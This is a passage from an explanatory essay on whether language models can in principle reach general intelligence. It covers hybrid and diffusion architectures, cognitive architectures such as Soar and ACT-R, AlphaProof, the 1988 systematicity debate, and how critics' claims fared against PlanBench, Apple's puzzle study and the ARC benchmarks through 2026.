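hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

The matrix A controls how much of the old summary is kept, and B controls what the new token adds. The computation per token stays constant, whereas with attention it grows with the length of the text. But a fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of a long document, so designers add some attention layers that can look up earlier tokens exactly. In Jamba, a model that AI21 Labs released in 2024, one layer in eight uses attention. Such a hybrid is a new network architecture, but it still predicts the next token, so the in-principle claim covers it. A public bet between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, due in January 2027, depends on whether the leading models are still "transformer-like", which is hard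 to judge for a hybrid.

Diffusion language models raise the opposite problem. During training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to restore them from the tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in some of them on each pass, in any order. Some versions can also replace tokens they have already filled in. LLaDA, an eight-billion-weight model from 2025, works this way with an ordinary transformer and ordinary text. A diffusion model isn't a next-token predictor, so the in-principle claim, read literally, doesn't cover it. Most people would still call it a language model, and if one reached AGI, many would say LLMs had succeeded.

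### How Soar and ACT-R work

Many calls for a new architecture are for a new cognitive architecture, with the neural network unchanged. Cognitive scientists have been building such architectures since the 1970s, and *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) compares two of the best known.

Soar and ACT-R have the same main parts. Working memory holds the current situation and goals. Procedural memory holds rules for what to do under certain conditions, and declarative memory holds facts and, in Soar, past experiences. On each cycle, the architecture compares the rules with working memory and selects one internal action, which may start a movement or retrieve a fact. In models of human behaviour, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Neither architecture has a separate planning module, so planning emerges from many cycles.

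Suppose a household robot running Soar has to fetch a cup and there are two closed cupboards. Some rules propose opening the left one and others the right one. If no rule prefers either, Soar detects an impasse and creates a substate, a temporary workspace for the problem of choosing. There the robot might retrieve a memory of last finding a cup on the left. Once this settles the choice, the substate disappears and Soar writes a new rule that prefers the left cupboard in similar situations, so the robot can act at once next time. Soar's developers call this form of learning chunking.

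ACT-R's designers mainly wanted to model people, so they gave it tighter limits. Its working memory is a fixed set of buffers that hold one item each, while Soar's can grow without limit. Each fact in ACT-R's long-term memory has an activation, which in the standard version is

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use of the fact, and d, usually 0.5, sets the speed of forgetting. At that value, a use four hours ago adds half as much to the sum as a use one hour ago. Facts with high activation are quicker and easier to retrieve, so researchers can use activation to predict how long people take to remember something and when they will fail.

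According to *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), these architectures lost popularity in AI because programmers had to write many of their rules by hand and because the rules worked only in domains that logical statements could describe.

### How LLM agents rebuild the same parts

Sumers and colleagues suggested that an LLM could replace the rules. A rule in such a system rewrites a text X as another text Y. An LLM assigns a probability P(Y | X) to every possible continuation Y of a text X, so it resembles an enormous set of rules that nobody had to write. The surrounding program maintains working memory and puts the relevant parts into each prompt. On each cycle, the program can have the LLM propose and evaluate several actions. The program then carries out the best one and records the result.

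*Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) compares the parts of older architectures with those of published LLM agents. Laird co-created Soar, one of the older architectures, so he has an interest in showing that there is something to learn from it.

| Part | Soar or ACT-R | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | graph in Soar, buffers in ACT-R | context window, which MemGPT manages by moving text in and out |
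| Memory of facts | semantic memory | searchable notes, as in A-MEM |
| Memory of events | episodic memory in Soar | diaries of simulated villagers in Generative Agents |
| Skills | rules | programs that Voyager writes for the game Minecraft |
| Decision cycle | propose, select, apply | think, act and observe, as in ReAct |
| Turning solved problems into skills | chunking in Soar, a similar process in ACT-R | partial, as in Voyager and ExpeL |
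| Commitment and reconsideration | selecting and retracting actions in Soar | largely missing |

The matches between language model agents and cognitive architectures are often loose. The villagers in Generative Agents retrieve memories by recency, importance and relevance, which is close to what ACT-R does. But they cannot deliberately search for a memory, and they summarise their experience at fixed intervals, for example after every 100 observations, regardless of where one episode ended and another began. ReAct has no step at which the agent commits to a plan, so it has no procedure for deciding when to abandon one. ExpeL draws general lessons from its attempts at a task, but only in a separate training stage, while Soar learns as it works. Wray and colleagues predict that adding the missing parts would help, and leave the prediction for others to test.

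Even when an agent has separate memory stores, they may work alike. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* distinguishes facts from experiences, but *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that the framework doesn't give them different update rules. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while a record of yesterday's conversation should usually fade.

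Researchers have since built several of the missing parts. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) examined ten older architectures and 42 recent systems with specialised mechanisms. They graded how fully each recent system reproduced an older mechanism, from a resemblance in name only to a process that changes its own future behaviour with experience. Some memory and skill-learning systems reached the top grade, often without any sign that their designers had borrowed from the older work. The remaining gaps were mostly in how parts work together. No system they reviewed had Soar's complete sequence, in which a specific kind of impasse opens an isolated workspace and the solution becomes a permanent rule. The grades describe the best examples they found, and nobody has yet checked the grades independently. The grades also do not measure whether an added part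 makes an agent more capable.

Soar has had nearly all these parts for decades without coming close to general intelligence, so having them is not enough. It lacked the broad knowledge that LLMs have. Combining these parts with an LLM might therefore achieve more than either did alone, but a list of matching parts cannot establish that.

A cognitive architecture can also use a transformer as a component. Laird, Wray and colleagues have explored using one as a memory inside Soar and training it continuously on the agent's own experience. The network would be the same kind that LLMs use, but its weights would keep changing and Soar would control the agent. If such a system reached AGI, we would learn little about today's LLMs, even though the system included a transformer.

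### AlphaProof and the case for hybrids

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, connects a language model to Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, the model might generate a step that treats even and odd n separately. Lean would then replace the original goal with two smaller ones, and the model would generate a step for each. Lean rejects any invalid step, and the search program explores many sequences of steps until Lean accepts a complete proof. An invalid step wastes time but cannot get into the finished proof, so errors do not accumulate the way LeCun's formula assumes.

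Lean also supplies the training signal. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and training on each proof that Lean accepted made it better at solving harder problems. During the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on them, so its weights changed while it was in use, unlike those of ordinary LLMs.

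AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. The geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The systems had easier conditions than the human contestants, because people translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took up to three days. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later published the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Nature Asia (2025) reports that they acknowledged the method's limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

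Marcus and other supporters of neurosymbolic AI regard such systems as evidence for a view they held when most deep-learning researchers rejected it. They think neural networks are good at recognising patterns and suggesting ideas, while explicit symbols and rules are better for reliable reasoning. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, makes a similar case from psychology, comparing LLMs to human intuition and arguing that they need a separate system for deliberate, rule-governed thought. Much of his evidence about LLMs' limits comes from GPT-4 and earlier models, before developers trained models to reason at length.

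In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) extended this claim to commercial models that use tools. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he discussed Claude Code and concluded that adding some symbolic AI "can do a lot more than scaling alone".

AlphaProof supports him better than Claude Code does. In AlphaProof, Lean does part of the reasoning by checking whether each step follows from the last. Much of the code in Claude Code opens files, manages permissions and displays results, as in almost any modern program, so the amount of code reveals little about which part makes the system capable. A better test is to keep the model and change the program around it, called the harness. This can make a large difference. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one harness and 99.9% with another. But a large difference shows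 only that the model needed the right harness, and the same harness might do little with a weaker model.

Later results weaken the argument from mathematics. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad from models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without the formal proof checker Lean. A formal checker can guarantee that a proof is correct, which a written argument cannot, but it was evidently not necessary for solving problems of this difficulty.

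### The same dispute in 1988

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had a similar argument with supporters of neural networks, then known as connectionists, in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They began by observing that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built from reusable symbols, as sentences are built from words, because both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement.

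Fodor and Pylyshyn then presented connectionists with a dilemma. If a network doesn't represent thoughts as structures made of parts, nothing about its design guarantees that it will be systematic. It could learn to represent "John loves Mary" without being able to represent the reverse. If it does represent such structures and process them according to their form, it merely implements a symbolic system, so the symbolic theory explains thought and the network explains only how the brain or computer runs that system.

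Connectionists replied that a network could have structured representations without containing a conventional symbol system. Paul Smolensky gave the most precise version. He represented each word and each grammatical role as a vector, a list of numbers, and combined them with an operation called the tensor product, written ⊗:

John loves Mary = (John ⊗ lover) + (Mary ⊗ loved)

Mary loves John = (Mary ⊗ lover) + (John ⊗ loved)

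Both results are single patterns spread across the whole network, but a simple calculation can recover who loves whom. Smolensky thought that symbolic rules describe such a network only approximately, much as Newton's laws approximate the behaviour of matter governed by quantum mechanics. On this view the network does more than implement symbolic rules, because its behaviour can be explained exactly only at the level of the numbers. In 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to turn compressed codes for active sentences into codes for passive ones without first unpacking them into words.

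Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that these examples showed only that a network can be systematic, and argued that a symbolic design has to be. Connectionists answered that this standard is also a problem for symbolic systems, since a programmer could write one that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

Experiments on trained networks have since given mixed results. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that standard recurrent networks that had learned "walk twice" and "jump" usually failed on "jump twice". In 2023, they changed the training but still used a standard network, this time a transformer. After training on a long series of small artificial languages, it combined new words about as systematically as people did. LLMs have been much more systematic with facts in the prompt than with facts they had memorised. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in *The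 Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models generally had no such difficulty when the fact was in the prompt.

Critics still use the second half of the 1988 dilemma. When an LLM-based system does something they thought impossible, they can say that it must contain a symbolic system. This is a substantive claim if they can identify the symbolic part and show that the system fails without it, as they could try with Lean in AlphaProof. If the only evidence for the symbolic part is that the system succeeded, no success could count against the critics.

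### Is the boundary only a matter of degree?

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, questions whether there is a boundary at all. LeCun contrasts LLMs with world models, but Dubois argues that an LLM is a very restricted world model. In his definition, a world model has a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action. For an LLM, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the choice of a token. The transition simply adds the token to the text:

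T(s, a) = s followed by a

Dubois then describes a series of designs leading from LLMs to the world models LeCun wants. The first predicts several tokens at once instead of one, which DeepSeek-V3 already did in training. A later design predicts a compressed summary of the coming text, and one after that predicts its own next internal state. JEPA, LeCun's proposed design, is the furthest from LLMs and predicts an internal description of what will happen after an action. Dubois concludes that researchers can get from LLMs to world models gradually.

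The formal part of the argument proves very little. A robot's world model should predict that a cup will fall if the robot pushes it off a table. In Dubois's version of an LLM, the transition function only adds the chosen token to the text, so adding "fell" to "The cup" gives "The cup fell". Everything the LLM has learned about cups is in the part that chooses the next token. A program that types random letters would satisfy the same definition. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and relies on separate evidence that LLMs represent the world internally. One example is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose internal activity revealed the board position with over 99% accuracy.

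The series of designs is also less gradual than Dubois suggests, because the last step, JEPA, removes several restrictions together, not exactly one as he says. All the earlier designs can learn from ordinary text, of which there are about 10¹³ tokens. JEPA needs records of what happened after particular actions, and Dubois puts the supply at about 10⁹ samples. These numbers are not directly comparable, since a sample can hold far more information than a token. But he agrees that the best network for this kind of prediction is unknown, and he himself calls this step the "true break".

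Even a gradual series of designs could contain an abrupt change in ability. For example, the class of problems a transformer can solve depends on how fast its chain of thought is allowed to grow with the length of the input.

Dubois's series also runs in only one direction, from predicting tokens to predicting states. Byrnes doubts LLMs because they do not keep learning after training, and a JEPA model with frozen weights would have the same defect. A transformer that kept learning from its own experience would avoid this defect, even if it still predicted one token at a time.

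A forecaster can therefore use the critic's reason, rather than a system's label, to decide which systems the claim covers. A claim based on accumulating errors covers systems that cannot detect and repair their mistakes, which excludes AlphaProof. One based on the lack of lasting learning covers reasoning models, state-space hybrids and diffusion models, because all of them keep their weights fixed during use. A next-token predictor that reached AGI by updating its weights during use would refute the in-principle claim as usually worded but support Byrnes's explanation of what LLMs had been missing.

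## How have earlier claims of a gap fared?

If a critic's argument implies that language models will fail at a particular task, anyone can test that prediction. Four such claims with useful track records come from a remark by LeCun about objects on tables, a set of planning problems, an Apple study of puzzles, and the abstract puzzles Chollet designed to measure intelligence. Later systems closed most of each gap, but they did so in different ways, only some of which count against the claim that language models cannot, in principle, reach general intelligence.

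### LeCun's object on a table

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, released in January 2022, LeCun asked Fridman to imagine putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too. LeCun said he believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text is "never going to learn about this". He compared learning from text to Cyc, whose staff had spent decades writing down everyday facts. They hoped common sense would emerge, which LeCun called "basically hopeless".

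LeCun argues that people don't write down what everybody knows, and that a model can't learn what nobody has written down. Both claims are doubtful. Physics textbooks explain friction, and novels often describe people bumping tables and spilling cups. A model also doesn't need to read the exact fact. If it learns from texts about trays, carts and ships that things resting on a moving surface usually move with it, it can apply the same pattern to a table.

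Nobody seems to have tested the remark in a controlled experiment. Instead, people typed the question into newer models. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that, a year after LeCun's prediction, GPT-4 could easily reason about such physical interactions. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, but users also reported correct answers from GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text.

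The example then became famous, and later models were probably trained on it and its answer, so unfamiliar questions are better evidence. In xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023), a neuroscientist's blog post, GPT-4 suggested four ways to eat soup without a spoon. Two were sensible (drinking the soup and borrowing a spoon), but the other two were absurd, including using a fork as if it were a spoon. So a model that could answer LeCun's question still made strange mistakes about ordinary things. The post then used a database of 1,854 everyday objects to measure how much intuitive physics GPT models had learned.

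Developers closed this gap with more data and larger networks, using ordinary next-token prediction. That counts against LeCun's reason, at least for physical facts that people can express in words, but it does not show that a text model could control a robot's hand.

LeCun kept his conclusion and relied more on the quantity of data. When he returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old had received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a language model. By 2026 his figure for the optic nerve was ten times lower and his figure for text was five times higher, which made the two nearly equal, but his conclusion did not change. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a 2025 talk in which he repeated his claim about scaling alone. Unlike his table remark, that claim doesn't name a question that a language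 model should be unable to answer.

### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested how well LLMs can plan since 2022. Many of its test problems come from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to build a required stack. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The hand must lift C, put it on the table, pick up A and stack it on B. A program can check any proposed plan by carrying it out.

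*PlanBench* (2022), which introduced the tests, concluded that LLMs were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change", but limited this verdict to "as of right now". Kambhampati and his colleagues went further in a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, arguing that autoregressive LLMs cannot plan or check plans by themselves.

The group also disguised the problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking it becomes "overcome", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The prompt explains the rules in these terms, so the logical problem is the same. A planner that works from the rules should do equally well on both versions, while a model that relies on familiar texts about blocks should do worse on the disguised one. A third version replaces the names with random strings.

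| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | no five-block problem solved | near zero | near zero |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about a third | a few percent | none |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 62.6% | a few percent at most | none |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 and InstructGPT could not produce a correct plan of more than eight steps, although some of their incorrect plans ran to 18. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested whether ordinary LLMs could solve block problems disguised with strange words if the prompt explained how to translate those words back into blocks. The researchers reasoned that a model that can combine two skills should do far better with this help,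 but the models improved only slightly.

OpenAI's o1 was the first model to do well on both versions. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1 also solved 94% of 200 problems in another domain, which allowed more choices at each step, and 52% of the disguised ones. But on 110 larger Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, it solved fewer than a quarter. It also took 82 seconds on average to attempt a disguised problem, while Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second.

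A new training method therefore closed most of the original gap, but the disguised problems remained harder. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models on problems from a planning competition in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary problems as LAMA, a strong classical planner. All the language models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

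Kambhampati's group praised o1's scores as a very large improvement, but classed o1 as a "large reasoning model" (LRM) rather than an LLM, because its training had rewarded correct answers as well as imitation of text. But if o1 isn't an LLM, its results can't refute the claim that LLMs can't plan, and that claim then covers hardly any leading model.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple wrote in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities" and might be approaching fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

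They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten disks need 1,023. The other three involved jumping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

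Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini showed a similar pattern. They did no better than models that answered without a chain of thought on the easiest puzzles, did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and fell to zero accuracy on harder ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had tokens left. Including the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference.

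Alex Lawsen, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He wrote it with Claude's help and later described it as a joke that had got out of hand. His first objection was that the models had to list every move, so a long solution might not fit into the output. Some models wrote that the pattern was clear and stopped, which the Apple team's checker counted as a failure. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly.

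The output limit explains only some of the failures. The Apple team allowed 64,000 tokens, which at about ten tokens per move is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not 13. Claude's accuracy had already dropped sharply at around eight disks, which require only 255 moves. Lawsen calculated a much lower limit because he wrongly assumed that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. His test with a program is also weaker evidence than it looks, since many programming textbooks contain the solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

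Lawsen's second objection was correct. In the river puzzle, several pairs, each made up of a person and their agent, have to cross in a small boat, and no person may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. But the models had also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

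In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the Apple team's tests. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that output length no longer mattered, but the models still struggled at about eight disks. Once the researchers removed the impossible cases from the river puzzle, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. The Apple team had found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but its river results were poor evidence of a general limit on reasoning.

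A few months later, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), used a small, inexpensive model and changed the program around it. For each move, the program gave a fresh copy of the model the current position and the procedure, and asked for the next move only. It repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of the others. If each vote is independent and correct with probability p, and there are only two candidate answers, the winning answer is correct with probability

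pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one move in a million would still be wrong, so the whole solution would succeed about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises that to about 99%. This is the same exponential formula that LeCun used to argue against LLMs, but with an error rate so low that a million steps are feasible. The method works because the puzzle divides into small steps whose procedure is already known, so it doesn't help a model that has to work out what the steps are.

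Marcus had welcomed the Apple study in an essay headlined *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, but drew a narrower lesson, that LLMs are no substitute for well-specified conventional algorithms. In a later reply to critics, he accepted that the output limit was a fair point for the longest puzzles, but pointed out that the eight-disk puzzle was well within it. He also agreed that people make mistakes on such puzzles, but thought we should expect machines to do better. Meyerson's result is compatible with Marcus's lesson, because a conventional program divided up the work and counted the votes. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that systems containing an LLM face a fundamental barrier.

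### What an ARC puzzle tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner with every cell correct. In one task, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, every area that the lines completely enclose has turned yellow. The solver has to notice that a line with a gap encloses nothing, and colour the new grid accordingly.

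The tasks in Chollet's test require very little knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, counting and shapes. Each has its own rule, so memorising old tasks should not help much with new ones. When asked about the test on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, LeCun said it was far outside his "radar screen" and not really relevant in the short term.

Language models did badly for several years. GPT-3 solved none of the tasks when it had to answer directly, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had won a 2020 competition by solving about 20%. In June 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, arguing that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs retrieve and apply memorised patterns, and cannot put together a new program for a task unlike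 anything they have seen.

Within days, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, scored 50% on a public set of tasks using GPT-4o. His program prompted the model to write thousands of small Python programs for each task, ran them on the examples and kept those that gave the right results. Chollet saw this as an example of the approach he had recommended, in which a neural network guides a search through programs. Even so, the code around the LLM produced a large gain without any change to the LLM itself.

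### o3 and Chollet's reading of it

In December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that a preview of the reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on tasks that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. It scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of ARC's public training set, as the rules allowed. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

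Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do. He also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, guided by a separate evaluator, much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves. If so, o3 was doing the kind of program search that he thought LLMs lacked, and its programs were instructions in ordinary language.

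OpenAI's researchers described it differently. Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from more of the same training. If so, Chollet was right to predict that imitating text and answering immediately would not be enough, but he underestimated what the same kind of network could do after further training. OpenAI did not publish the details needed to determine which description was correct.

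Chollet also wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In March 2025, ARC Prize released a harder set of tasks, ARC-AGI-2. At least two people had solved each task, while the available reasoning models scored below 5%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50%, and in February 2026 Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The cost also fell. ARC Prize estimated that o3's best result on the original tasks had cost about $4,500 per task, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher on them for less than $12 per task.

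### The small recursive networks

Two very small networks briefly offered a different way to solve ARC tasks. Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore start-up, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in mid-2025. HRM has only 27 million weights and was not trained on any text. It has a slow module and a fast one, loosely modelled on the brain, that repeatedly update each other. Its developers reported a score of 40.3% on the original ARC tasks, higher than several large reasoning models had achieved.

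ARC Prize tested HRM on unpublished tasks and measured 32% on the original version of ARC and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Its staff then ran an ablation, removing or replacing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only a few points. Most of the performance came from an outer loop that feeds the network's answer back to it for correction, especially during training. HRM also had to be trained on the example pairs from the tasks it would solve, so it could not take on a new task without further training.

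Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, simplified the design in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights in a single two-layer network. It keeps a question x, a current answer y and a scratchpad z. In each round it first improves the scratchpad several times and then uses the result to revise the answer:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated six times

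y ← f(y, z)

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) scored about 45% on the original ARC tasks and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 in its developer's own tests, and somewhat lower when ARC Prize tested it.

These networks are evidence that a tiny system with no knowledge of language can beat much larger ones on a narrow test. They are weak evidence for a new route to general intelligence, because each must be trained for one type of puzzle and can do nothing else. The ablation is also a reason not to assume that a new architecture explains a surprising result. HRM's design attracted the attention, but most of its performance came from repeated correction, which reasoning models can also do in a chain of thought. Later LLM-based systems performed far better than both networks.

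### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. A system's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people, so a system that wins by prolonged trial and error scores badly.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. A model can write notes and carry them from one turn to the next. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model has to work out the game again each time. The harness also drops the oldest moves once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI built its own version, which kept the reasoning and summarised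 the earlier part of a long game, a procedure called compaction. ARC Prize later introduced a similar arrangement called Provider Adapter.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, official score | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official score | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, OpenAI's own test | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

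The headline comparison in September 2026 was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. TNW's own early coverage had also made the mistake of comparing them directly. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so changing the model added 55 points. Changing Astra's harness added another 37. Sol had reached 38.3% with better memory alone, so both the model and the harness mattered.

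ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at every reasoning setting, including "none". With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were 3.66 times as fast and used about half as many tokens. Astra seems to have been able to solve the games all along, provided that it could remember what it had already worked out. This memory is within a single game and doesn't change the network's weights.

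Before the release, ARC Prize's researchers expected that even if an AI system solved a game, it would need many more actions than people to explore it. They had measured about 500 members of the public for comparison. Using the adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation had been wrong for leading models, which play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules. This measure of efficiency covers only actions in the game, not the vast amount of data used to train Astra or the cost of a full run, which was almost $19,000.

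Astra's notes are relevant to the claim that LLMs have no model of the world. It invented a shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a mechanism. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with patrolling guards, one program predicted where the guards would go and another compared those predictions with the guards' actual movements. These programs are explicit simulators of the kind LeCun says an LLM lacks, although they simulate a very simple world. Marcus could reply that writing and running programs is the symbolic reasoning he recommends.

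Greg Kamradt, who runs the ARC Prize Foundation, called the result "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the model. The foundation does not regard Astra as AGI. It had said at the release that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. Chollet reviewed this assessment before publication. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the results from the two harnesses, and the foundation is considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself.

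Chollet said in 2024 that he would keep looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so it would be unfair to call every new version of ARC a shifted goalpost. But each version has lasted less time than the one before, from five years for the original tasks to about one year for ARC-AGI-2 and about six months for ARC-AGI-3.

### Why the record is a biased sample

These cases don't show that language models overcome every weakness critics point out. People remember LeCun's table because he turned out to be wrong. A precise claim also gives developers something specific to work on, and a public benchmark with a prize is designed to do this. Suppose critics make 40 claims, ten of which name a test, and systems pass eight of those ten tests within five years. Someone who remembers only the famous reversals would put the systems' success rate at 100%, and someone who counts all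 ten tests would put it at 80%, but neither rate covers the 30 claims that don't name a test.

Vague claims are harder to refute. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls that in 2019 he posted many examples of silly answers from GPT-2 and concluded that LLMs lacked robust models of how events unfold over time. LeCun played down the criticism at the time. Marcus says he stands by his conclusion "100% even today". Most of the examples are long out of date, but he did not say how many correct answers, about what kinds of events, would be enough to count as "robust". A discussion in the comments on Astral Codex Ten was similar. One commenter quoted a critic's old claim about GPT-2 along with its examples, and the critic insisted that his main claim had instead been that scaling training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning.

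That claim about scaling has held up better than the specific examples, and the history of the four gaps supports part of it. More text and larger networks alone were enough only for LeCun's table question. Progress on the others required reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, or a better harness. However, this is weak evidence about the next few years, because no leading company now relies on pure scaling.

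Optimists have a poor record too. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded forecasts about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. Elon Musk had expected that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code within six months. Marcus correctly forecast that no system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year. Taylor also notes a selection effect here, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish short-term predictions.

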